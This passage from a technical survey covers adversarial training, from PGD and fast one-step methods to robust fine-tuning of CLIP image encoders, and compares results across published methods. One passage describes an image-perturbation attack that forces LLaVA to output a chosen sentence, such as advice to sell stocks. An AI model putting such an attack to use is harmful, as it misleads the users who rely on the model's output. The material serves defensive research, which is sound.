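| APT | 3 | $2\epsilon/3$ | $\epsilon$ | 2 | 100% |
| TRADES | 10 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 2.3 | 100% |

With a ratio of 1, a search that starts at the clean image can just reach every corner of the allowed set, but one that starts at a random point will often fall short. In the CIFAR-10 setting, a value that starts at −8 can reach only +6. With APT's ratio of 2, a value can cross the whole range, but only if every step goes in the right direction. TRADES has more room to spare than a random-start search with the same ratio, because it starts very close to the clean image and needs to move each value by only about one budget to reach any corner.

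A search with more steps can correct its direction more often, even when the total distance is the same. Three steps of $2\epsilon/3$ and thirty steps of $\epsilon/15$ both cover $2\epsilon$, but the first search computes the gradient three times and the second thirty times. More steps find more errors. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven steps, classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps of the same size.

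### What 100,000 restarts can show

PGD stops at a local maximum, and a deep network's loss may have many. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, using 100,000 random starts per image and running until the loss levelled off. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, but the searches ended at different points. Two end points were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed set would be, and their directions from the clean image were close to perpendicular. On the line between two of these maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but remained well above its value at a random point.

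These results are good evidence that one run of PGD does about as well as many, but not that PGD finds the highest loss in the set. Mądry and colleagues say that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist. If PGD reached a better maximum from 0.003% of random starts, 100,000 restarts would have had about a 95% chance of finding it. But a region can be far harder to hit than that and still be nearly as wide as the allowed set. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so a box 1% narrower than the set in every direction holds less than one ten-trillionth of its volume.

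Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone. Later tests suggest that this is nearly, but not entirely, true of PGD-trained networks. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which compares over twenty training methods under equal conditions, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model with averaged weights scored 54.17% under fifty steps of PGD and 50.49% under AutoAttack. Fifty steps of PGD therefore missed a harmful perturbation on nearly 4% of the images.

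### The cost of the inner loop

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes one more of each. Training with $K$ steps needs $K+1$ pairs of passes per mini-batch, so seven-step training needs eight pairs where ordinary training needs one. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), seven-step training on CIFAR-10 took 5,418 minutes and ordinary training took 780, a factor of 6.9. The factor may be below eight because the attack needs gradients only for the pixels, so its backward passes can skip those for the weights.

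Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training removes almost all of this added computation. A backward pass that computes gradients for the weights can also compute the gradient for the pixels with little extra work, so their method updates both the weights and the perturbation from the same pass. It repeats each mini-batch $m$ times in a row, so that the perturbation gets several steps, and divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total work constant. The next mini-batch starts from the last perturbation.

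With $m=8$, free training took 785 minutes. The model scored 85.96% on clean images and 46.33% under twenty-step PGD with ten restarts, while the seven-step model scored 87.25% and 45.53%. Oddly, the first perturbation on each new mini-batch comes from different images. The method also limits how many steps an image can get, because too many repeats in a row lower clean accuracy. It was still in use in 2025, when Awad and colleagues trained 36 architectures this way.

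### How one-step training fails

Another way to reduce computation is to set $K=1$ and train on FGSM examples, which takes two forward-backward passes per mini-batch. This works for small perturbation budgets because the loss is close to linear over such short distances. For larger budgets, Mądry and colleagues found that the network learned to handle the FGSM images but had no robustness to PGD and did poorly on clean images.

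FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label using a simple, predictable rule. The perturbation can therefore carry information about the label, and the network can learn to infer the label from it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* calls this label leaking.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting and described how suddenly it can happen. The model becomes fairly robust during training, then its accuracy under PGD drops to zero within an epoch or two. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one such collapse on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step had been solving the inner problem well.

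The cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Training had made the loss surface so curved that the gradient at the clean image was almost useless for predicting the loss elsewhere in the allowed set. The similarity also collapsed in a one-layer network with four filters, where the cause was visible. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the similarity from 0.08 to 0.71.

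A collapsed model can even be less accurate under small perturbations than under larger ones. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) moved images different distances along the FGSM direction to test a collapsed model trained at 8/255. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but much lower at 2/255. The model had learned to classify images correctly near the distance used in training, but it made errors between there and the original images.

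Clean accuracy does not reveal this failure. One of Wong and colleagues' collapsed models scored 85.18% on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. When the failure occurs, accuracy under FGSM rises sharply while accuracy under PGD falls. Unlike robust overfitting, which appears gradually on test images, it shows up on the training data. Wong and colleagues therefore run five steps of PGD on a single training mini-batch at the end of each epoch and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. In the same setting, stopping in time preserved 38.86% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended early.

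### Does a random start fix it?

Wong and colleagues proposed starting the single step from a random point in the budget, as PGD does, and using a step size of $1.25\epsilon$ followed by projection. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training this way gave 46.06% accuracy under a fifty-step PGD attack with ten restarts, compared with zero for FGSM training that started from the clean image.

"Fast is better than free" concluded that one-step training can be as effective as PGD training, but its results were less favourable. Seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% robust accuracy when it used the same fast learning-rate schedule and half-precision arithmetic. Those two techniques account for most of the speed-up. With them, reaching 45% robust accuracy took 6.3 minutes with one-step training and 17.5 minutes with PGD, compared with more than 80 hours for the original PGD code. Using a single step therefore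 made training less than three times faster.

The random start also does not prevent collapse permanently. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it delayed collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

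Researchers disagree about why starting FGSM from a random point helps. Wong and colleagues thought that training needs varied perturbations from throughout the allowed set, whereas FGSM without a random start produces only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner before training on it. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD, so training doesn't need perturbations from the interior.

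Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is better over short distances. For $d$ pixel values, the root-mean-square length is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

At $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$ the formula gives a length of $0.89\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, about the same as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. With early stopping in both cases, plain FGSM with that step size did almost as well as the randomized version, at 45.35% against 45.60%. At $\alpha = 2\epsilon$ the formula gives $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, the length of a full FGSM step, and Wong and colleagues' model did collapse to zero at that step size.

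But perturbation length can't be the full explanation. Teymourian and colleagues point to N-FGSM, a one-step method that starts with noise of up to $2\epsilon$ and never projects back to the budget. Its perturbations are longer than FGSM's, yet it is more stable. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that the random start matters because it lets a model recover after it begins to overfit. In that work, plain FGSM training also stayed robust when a few batches of PGD followed each collapse.

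Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at the image and at a random nearby point have different directions. It prevented collapse even at a perturbation size of 32/255, but differentiating through a gradient made training about three times slower than with FGSM.

Pan and Yao's benchmark allows a fairer comparison, since every method trains the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for the same number of epochs:

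| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| Free training | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 s |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 s |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |

LIET, a one-step method by Pan, Yao and others, removes label information during training. It scores within half a point of PGD and takes 37% as long. GradAlign saves little time, and it was slower than PGD on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images.

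The table makes the unstable methods look more stable than they are, because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the highest ten-step PGD accuracy on held-out images. A run that collapses late can therefore still get a decent score, which is probably why plain FGSM has 37.28% and not zero. The PGD check is useful, but it can miss a failure. ELLE, another method meant to prevent collapse, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that at least one run nearly failed. Yet all three runs scored above 45% under ten-step PGD.

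Much of this trouble concerns budgets of 8/255 and above. At the smaller budgets usual for CLIP, the methods that Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared on CIFAR-10 performed almost equally well. They also saw no collapse on ImageNet under plain FGSM training at 2/255 or 4/255. So a few steps may well be enough at those budgets, although these experiments used classifiers trained from scratch, not CLIP.

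### SORA: choosing the step size from the curvature

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, keeps the single step but adjusts its size during training. As in free training, the backward pass that updates the weights can also return the pixel gradient $g'$ at the perturbed image. Comparing $g'$ with the gradient $g$ from before the step shows how much the loss surface curves between the two points.

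Let $r$ be the slope of the loss along the step direction after the step, divided by the slope before it:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)^\top g'}{\sum_i |g_i|}, \qquad \alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}$$

If the loss is quadratic along this direction, its slope changes at a constant rate, and the loss peaks where the slope reaches zero. If a step of $\alpha$ reduces the slope to 60% of its initial value ($r = 0.6$), the peak is at $2.5\alpha$. If $r$ is 1 or more, the slope isn't falling and the attacker should go as far as possible.

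In practice, SORA replaces the numerator with a constant, 0.02, uses a running average of $r$ over past batches, and caps $\alpha^*$ at $2\epsilon$. At a budget of 8/255, the cap applies whenever $r$ is above about 0.68. At $r = 0.5$, $\alpha^*$ is 0.04, or about 10/255. SORA then draws a separate step size between 0 and $\alpha^*$ for every pixel value and adds the step to a random start. It clips the result to valid pixel values but not to the budget, so some training perturbations are larger than the threat model allows.

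The step size for a batch thus comes from earlier batches and slightly older weights. Teymourian and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the weights change little in one update and because catastrophic overfitting affects all images at once.

The cosine similarity of the same two gradients, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, also gives an early warning, because it falls towards zero as the surface bends. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, it began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. PertAlign works with any one-step method and adds almost no computation, so it can be measured at every batch, whereas Wong and colleagues run their check once an epoch.

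SORA's clearest advantage is on PathMNIST, a set of small pathology images on which other fast methods tend to collapse. At 8/255 it scored 84.88% on clean images and 35.54% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM scored 74.86% and 1.90%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the gap in robustness was much smaller, 18.56% against 15.52%, though SORA's clean accuracy was about eight points higher. The other methods used the settings recommended in their papers, which is a disadvantage on unfamiliar data. But Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings and found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere.

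In SORA's ablation on PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step size lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random step size for each pixel lowered it only to 45.35%. On CIFAR-10, however, SORA used the largest permitted step in all but a few early batches, so the adaptation rarely changed the step size.

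## Training the weights of an image encoder

The search for a perturbation works the same way whichever parameters the defender trains. Mądry and colleagues trained every weight of a classifier, starting from random values. Most work on CLIP starts from OpenAI's pretrained model and adjusts the weights of its image encoder, which is called adversarial fine-tuning.

### Starting from random weights

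For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a ResNet with layers ten times the original width. After adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 8/255, it labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. The same network scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. On MNIST, which was much easier, the network scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, with a budget of 0.3.

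The 45.8% is for a white-box attack. Under seven steps of PGD, the network classified 50.0% of images correctly when the attack computed the perturbations on the network itself, and 64.2% when it computed them on an independently trained copy.

The network's width affected whether PGD training worked. Mądry and colleagues began with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks that could learn the digits in ordinary training gave the same class for every image after PGD training. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss.

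Ordinary training only has to separate the training images by class, whereas adversarial training has to keep the whole box of allowed perturbations around each image on the correct side of the boundary. That can require a more complicated boundary than a small network can represent. The loss also explains why such a network ignores its input. A model that gives each of ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of $\log 10$, or 2.30, on every image, whatever the attacker does. If a network can't get its worst-case loss below 2.30 by using the image, it minimizes that loss by ignoring the image.

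### Robustness on tasks the defender hasn't seen

A CIFAR-10 classifier faces the same ten classes in training and in use. CLIP's users choose their own classes, so the defender wants an encoder that is robust on tasks that didn't appear in training. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, write this aim as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_\mathcal{T}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

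where $\mathcal{T}$ is a classification task with its own classes and images. This is the min-max objective with one more average, over tasks. The defender has no samples from those tasks, so training uses a substitute dataset, usually ImageNet.

The robustness may not carry over from the substitute to other images, and changing the weights may destroy some of what CLIP learned in its original training. The methods below differ mainly in how they deal with these two risks.

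The results also depend on the size of the encoder. CLIP's vision transformers have names such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. The letter after the hyphen gives the model's size (base, large or huge), and the number is the width in pixels of the square patches the model divides an image into.

### TeCoA: class names as the classifier

Mao and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). It treats CLIP as an ordinary classifier whose last layer happens to come from text:

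1. Put each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names into a template such as "a photo of a", and compute the text embeddings. These stay fixed.
2. For each image in a mini-batch, run PGD to find the perturbation that most increases the cross-entropy over the 1,000 classes.
3. Update the image encoder to lower the cross-entropy on the perturbed images.

With the temperature included, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), g(t_{y_i}))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), g(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

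Training an image encoder's weights with the min-max objective is standard adversarial training. Mao and colleagues applied it to a ViT-B/32 for ten epochs, using two PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 1/255.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the loss. The only text embeddings it uses are those of ImageNet's class names, so training can distort the image embeddings in ways that hurt other classes without raising the loss. It also ignores the length of an image embedding, because multiplying $f_\theta(x)$ by any positive number leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. Training can therefore change the lengths without affecting the loss. This doesn't affect a zero-shot classifier, but LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the embeddings without normalising them, so a change in length alters their input.

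### FARE: holding on to the original embeddings

Schlarmann and colleagues therefore drop both the labels and the text. Their method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), keeps a frozen copy $f_0$ of the original encoder and trains on the squared distance from its output:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)-f_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

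The attacker perturbs the image to move its embedding as far as possible from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, and the defender trains the new encoder to reduce that distance. Since $\delta_i = 0$ is also allowed, a small loss means that the new encoder's embeddings of clean images are also close to the original ones. Any system built on the original encoder can then use the new one.

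At the first update, $f_\theta$ is identical to $f_0$, so the distance and its gradient are both zero at $\delta_i = 0$. PGD therefore can't start from the clean image and needs a random starting point.

Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small change in the embedding can't change its similarity to any text by much:

$$\big|\cos(f_\theta(x), g(t))-\cos(f_0(x), g(t))\big| \le \frac{2\,\|f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|f_0(x)\|_2, \|f_\theta(x)\|_2\big)}$$

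The proof holds for any two embeddings, so it covers perturbed images as well as clean ones. But CLIP's labels often depend on small differences in similarity. In OpenAI's example of the diagram, the correct label's similarity was only about 0.055 higher than the next label's. The bound guarantees that the label stays the same only if each similarity changes by less than half of that, so the embedding can move by at most about 1.4% of its length. The theorem gives a reason to use the loss, but experiments are needed to show that it works.

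### What TeCoA and FARE give up

For a direct comparison, Schlarmann and colleagues trained a ViT-L/14 with each method for two epochs on ImageNet, using ten PGD steps. This took about 0.2% of the computation that went into the original CLIP. They tested on ImageNet and on thirteen other datasets, using the first two attacks in AutoAttack:

| Encoder | Training budget | ImageNet clean | ImageNet at 4/255 | Other datasets clean | Others at 2/255 | Others at 4/255 |
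|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Because TeCoA fits the encoder to ImageNet, training with it at 2/255 raised clean accuracy there by more than five points but lowered the average on the other datasets by thirteen. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1% with TeCoA but only to 70.5% with FARE. FARE is less robust than TeCoA on ImageNet, whose labels it does not use. When trained at 2/255, it was also less robust than TeCoA to attacks at 4/255.

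FARE reduced clean accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite photographs from 62.6% to 25.4%, slightly below TeCoA's 26.1%. ImageNet contains few such images, so the loss does little to preserve their embeddings.

FARE's half-point lead in the last column is also less meaningful than it seems, because most of it comes from PCAM, one of the thirteen datasets. The task in PCAM is to classify tissue samples as containing cancer or not. A model that always gives the same answer scores about 50%, and the FARE encoder scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack. Without PCAM, the averages at 4/255 are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. At 2/255, FARE's lead is larger and doesn't depend on PCAM.

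In trials with FARE on a ViT-B/32, raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 increased robust accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255 from 29.6% to 34.2%, but lowered clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower rate. Replacing the squared distance with a sum of absolute differences had almost no effect.

The gap between FARE and TeCoA is clearer in LLaVA. Its captions for images from the COCO dataset were scored with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. On clean images, LLaVA scored 115.5 with the original encoder, 102.4 with FARE and 88.3 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the scores were 3.1, 40.9 and 35.3, respectively.

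Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. At 4/255, the attack succeeded on all 150 attempts with the original encoder and never succeeded with either encoder trained at 4/255. These attacks ran for 10,000 steps. Attacks of 500 steps succeeded much less often, so a shorter test would have made the original system look safer than it was.

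### One description of a class or many

TeCoA uses one template for each class name, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes its adversarial images too specific. They perturbed photographs of six kinds of animal to lower their similarity to "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and this similarity fell for every image. Similarity to richer descriptions written by a language model fell for only 64.8% of the same images, and for only 28.6% when the measure matched the descriptions to parts of the image.

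Their method, SAFT, asks a language model for many descriptions of each class. It then discards those that stray from the class's meaning, since a language model might describe a dog as a winged mythical creature. If $t_{y,1},\dots,t_{y,J}$ are the remaining descriptions of class $y$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\cos\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), g(t_{y,j})\big)$$

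and the defender trains the encoder to bring the perturbed image back towards the descriptions. The attack needs little extra work per step. Once the text embeddings have unit length, the average of the similarities equals the similarity with each description's embedding averaged into a single vector, up to a constant factor.

Zhang and colleagues report that SAFT raised average robust accuracy on fifteen unseen datasets by at least 3.85 points over earlier methods and had the second-highest clean accuracy. The method is more complex, because its training data depend on another model's descriptions and on a filter for that model's mistakes.

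The animal experiment is weaker evidence for the explanation. Lower similarity to the true class doesn't necessarily cause an error, because the prediction also depends on similarity to the wrong classes. The attack in this experiment only lowered similarity to the true class, while TeCoA's cross-entropy attack also raises similarity to the wrong classes.

### AdvFLYP: fine-tuning on captioned images

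Xing and colleagues change both the training data and the loss. They argue that adversarial fine-tuning should match images with captions, as CLIP's original training did. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses a million image–caption pairs from the web, which is slightly fewer images than ImageNet has.

For each batch of 256 image-text pairs, PGD searches jointly for the image perturbations that most increase CLIP's contrastive loss. Training then updates the image encoder to lower the same loss on the perturbed images, while the text encoder stays frozen. Xing and colleagues used a ViT-B/32, a perturbation budget of 1/255 and two PGD steps of 1/255 each.

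Captions from the web are often inaccurate, and attacking badly matched pairs can distort the embeddings. The full version of AdvFLYP therefore adds two penalties. One keeps the embedding of each perturbed image close to two others: the trained encoder's embedding of the clean image and the original encoder's embedding of the perturbed image. If the rows of $X$ are unit-length embeddings of the $m$ images in a batch, this penalty is

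$$\frac{1}{m}\Big[\big\|X_\theta^{\text{adv}}-X_\theta^{\text{clean}}\big\|_F+\big\|X_\theta^{\text{adv}}-X_0^{\text{adv}}\big\|_F\Big]$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The other penalty makes the same two comparisons between the probabilities with which the encoders match images to captions, using the KL divergence.

The two penalties improve different kinds of accuracy. Averaged over fourteen datasets, basic AdvFLYP scored 54.27% on clean images and 34.94% under AutoAttack at 1/255. The penalty on embeddings raised clean accuracy to 57.50% and left robustness almost unchanged. The penalty on probabilities raised robust accuracy to 37.40% but lowered clean accuracy slightly. Using both gave 55.84% clean accuracy and 37.74% robust accuracy.

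AdvFLYP differs from TeCoA in both its loss and its training data, and Xing and colleagues ran two further experiments that help to separate their effects. In the first, they used the contrastive loss on ImageNet, with class names in a template as the captions, and found no improvement over earlier methods. One likely reason is that the loss treats every other text in the batch as wrong. A random batch of 256 ImageNet images contains about 33 pairs that share a class, so the encoder learns to push some images away from a correct description. In the second, a vision-language model wrote a separate caption for each ImageNet image. The contrastive loss then beat earlier methods, but by less than with web data. Both the captions and the variety of images therefore seem to help.

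AdvFLYP does worse on ImageNet itself than PMG-AFT, which trains on ImageNet with a KL penalty added to TeCoA's loss. The full version of AdvFLYP scored 52.43% on clean images and 31.15% under ten steps of PGD at 1/255, compared with 61.74% and 39.42% for PMG-AFT. AdvFLYP was ahead on four datasets that show ImageNet-type objects in other styles or settings, such as drawings, but usually by only about a point.

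### Full weights or low-rank updates

The methods so far update every weight in the image encoder. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper alternative that freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 weights. With a rank of 2, $B$ has two columns and $A$ has two rows, so training adjusts only 3,072 numbers. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original.

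*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvCLIP-LoRA, which combines LoRA with adversarial training. The method trains rank-2 updates to both the image and text encoders, using one to sixteen labelled images per class. This makes it practical to keep separate updates for every task, but each set of updates is for the classes it was trained on. TeCoA, FARE and AdvFLYP are instead intended to produce one encoder that works on unseen tasks.

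The stated objective is

$$\min_{A,B}\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[F(W_0+BA, \delta; \xi)\big]$$

where $F$ is the loss on training data $\xi$. The maximum is outside the average, so as written the attacker must use one perturbation for all images, which weakens the attack. The published algorithm matches the formula: it keeps a single $\delta$ from one iteration to the next, moves it along the average gradient for the batch, and then updates $A$ and $B$.

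Ghiasvand and colleagues prove that this algorithm finds a point where the gradient of the worst-case loss has length at most $\nu$. The number of iterations it needs is proportional to $1/\nu^2$, and the number of gradients it computes is proportional to $1/\nu^4$.

The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, that its gradients and the matrices $A$ and $B$ stay bounded, and that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation. Strong concavity means that for some $\mu > 0$ and any two perturbations $\delta$ and $\delta'$,

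$$f(\delta') \le f(\delta)+\nabla f(\delta)^\top(\delta'-\delta)-\frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta'-\delta\|_2^2$$

The loss is then dome-shaped, with a single peak that gradient steps can reach reliably. The theorem's bound on the number of iterations grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches zero.

Networks don't meet this assumption. The loss dipped between the separate maxima that Mądry and colleagues found, which a concave function can't do. Even the logistic classifier with two weights doesn't meet the assumption, because its loss is convex in the perturbation. The theorem therefore describes a simpler problem than the one AdvCLIP-LoRA is applied to in practice. It also guarantees only a small gradient, which doesn't imply a low loss.

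In the experiments, several updates of $\delta$ per iteration worked better than the single update in the theorem. With sixteen images per class from ImageNet and a ViT-B/16, ordinary LoRA scored 73.41% on clean images and 5.51% under PGD. AdvCLIP-LoRA scored 72.03% on clean images and 30.24% under PGD with one update, and 67.00% and 57.56% with ten. With one image per class, ten updates lowered clean accuracy to 42.88%.

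The robust accuracies that Ghiasvand and colleagues report are probably too high. They trained with a budget of 10 but ran PGD with a budget of 2, apparently on the 0–255 scale, and they didn't use AutoAttack. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, LoRA without adversarial training kept 31.05% accuracy under their PGD attack. Xing and colleagues reduced undefended CLIP to 0.43% on the same dataset using AutoAttack at half the budget. The models differ, but an attack that leaves an undefended model with 31% accuracy is unlikely to find most of the errors in a defended one.

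### ΔCLIP: adversarial training from the start

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a new image encoder, ΔCLIP, on adversarial images from the beginning, rather than fine-tuning one that had already learned fragile features. They used DataComp-1B, a web collection of over a billion image–text pairs, with half of the captions rewritten by a model. As in AdvFLYP, the attacker raises CLIP's contrastive loss and the defender lowers it. The objective also includes a loss for generating captions. The text encoder was trained beforehand on clean data and stayed frozen.

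To keep the cost manageable, they began with small images and weak attacks:

| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | Budget | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

An image in the first stage has a ninth as many patches as one in the third. By a rough count of patches and passes, the whole schedule takes about a ninth of the computation needed to train on all the samples with the third stage's settings. Training still took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips and used more than 2,000 times as many samples as FARE.

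ΔCLIP did far better than fine-tuned encoders. On ImageNet, it scored 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under attacks at 4/255, without training on ImageNet. TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255 scored 42.5% and 35.4% under the same attacks. On Stanford Cars, ΔCLIP classified 88.0% of images correctly at 4/255, compared with 12.7% for FARE. EuroSAT was an exception, where ΔCLIP scored 5.0% and FARE scored 11.1%.

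Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting in the fine-tuned models, which were adversarially trained only on ImageNet. This is plausible given TeCoA's results on other datasets. But ΔCLIP is a ViT-H/14 that takes images 336 pixels wide, while the TeCoA and FARE encoders are smaller ViT-L/14 models that take images 224 pixels wide. ΔCLIP was also trained with perturbations of up to 8/255. The capacity experiments of Mądry and colleagues suggest that size alone would help, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from starting adversarial training early.

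A further experiment supports an early start more directly. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained all of LLaVA on images perturbed to make it predict the wrong next word. Training collapsed with the ordinary CLIP encoder but worked with ΔCLIP. It raised accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, from 41.1% to 52.4% under perturbations of 8/255, while accuracy on clean images fell from 74.8% to 69.5%.

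### Robust text encoders

AdvCLIP-LoRA updates the text encoder too, but its attacker still changes only pixels. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), by Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and others, applies FARE's idea to the text encoder. The attacker changes characters in a text, and training keeps the embedding of the altered text close to the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered text. This is useful in image search or image generation, where users type the text, but less so in zero-shot classification, where the defender normally writes it.

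### Which methods lead

Xing and colleagues compared the main fine-tuning methods on ViT-B/32 encoders, all trained with a budget of 1/255. The figures are averages over fourteen datasets. They tested only four of the trained encoders at larger budgets.

| Method | Clean | PGD at 1/255 | AutoAttack at 1/255 | AutoAttack at 2/255 | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 59.45% | 21.92% | 20.97% | – | – |
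| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.77% | 32.17% | 16.57% | 2.49% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 35.85% | 33.89% | 17.00% | 2.26% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 37.93% | 0.07% | – | – |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 35.99% | 34.94% | 19.01% | 4.15% |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.84% | 39.15% | 37.74% | 20.35% | 3.98% |

At 1/255, AdvFLYP with both penalties is the most robust under either attack. Under AutoAttack, it leads on twelve of the fourteen datasets, losing to PMG-AFT on pets and to TeCoA and PMG-AFT on satellite images. FARE has the highest clean accuracy, though by this measure it is much less robust.

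FARE does much worse here than in the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, where it roughly matched TeCoA's robustness at the budget used in training. This may be partly because Xing and colleagues trained with two attack steps, while Schlarmann and colleagues used ten because they thought their short training might need a stronger attack. A fairer test would also train FARE at a larger budget, so that its clean accuracy matched AdvFLYP's, and then compare robustness.

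The ranking may well change at larger budgets. A ViT-B/32 that Schlarmann and colleagues trained with FARE at 4/255 averaged 33.7% at 2/255 and 21.9% at 4/255, far above anything in the last two columns. Its clean accuracy was 48.6%. Differences in evaluation are unlikely to explain the eighteen-point gap at 4/255, although they used different datasets, including PCAM, whose 50% baseline raises their average, and only two of AutoAttack's attacks. An encoder probably has to be trained at a budget well above 1/255 to withstand attacks at 4/255, and no published comparison has trained both AdvFLYP and FARE at 4/255.

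The table also leaves out SAFT and ΔCLIP. ΔCLIP has the best results at 4/255 of any encoder described here, but a defender who can't afford to train a model of that size has to choose among the fine-tuning methods.

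## Training a text prompt while the encoders stay frozen

A defender can also freeze CLIP's weights and apply standard adversarial training to the prompt alone, as Li and colleagues did in 2024 with adversarial prompt tuning (APT).

### Context vectors in place of words

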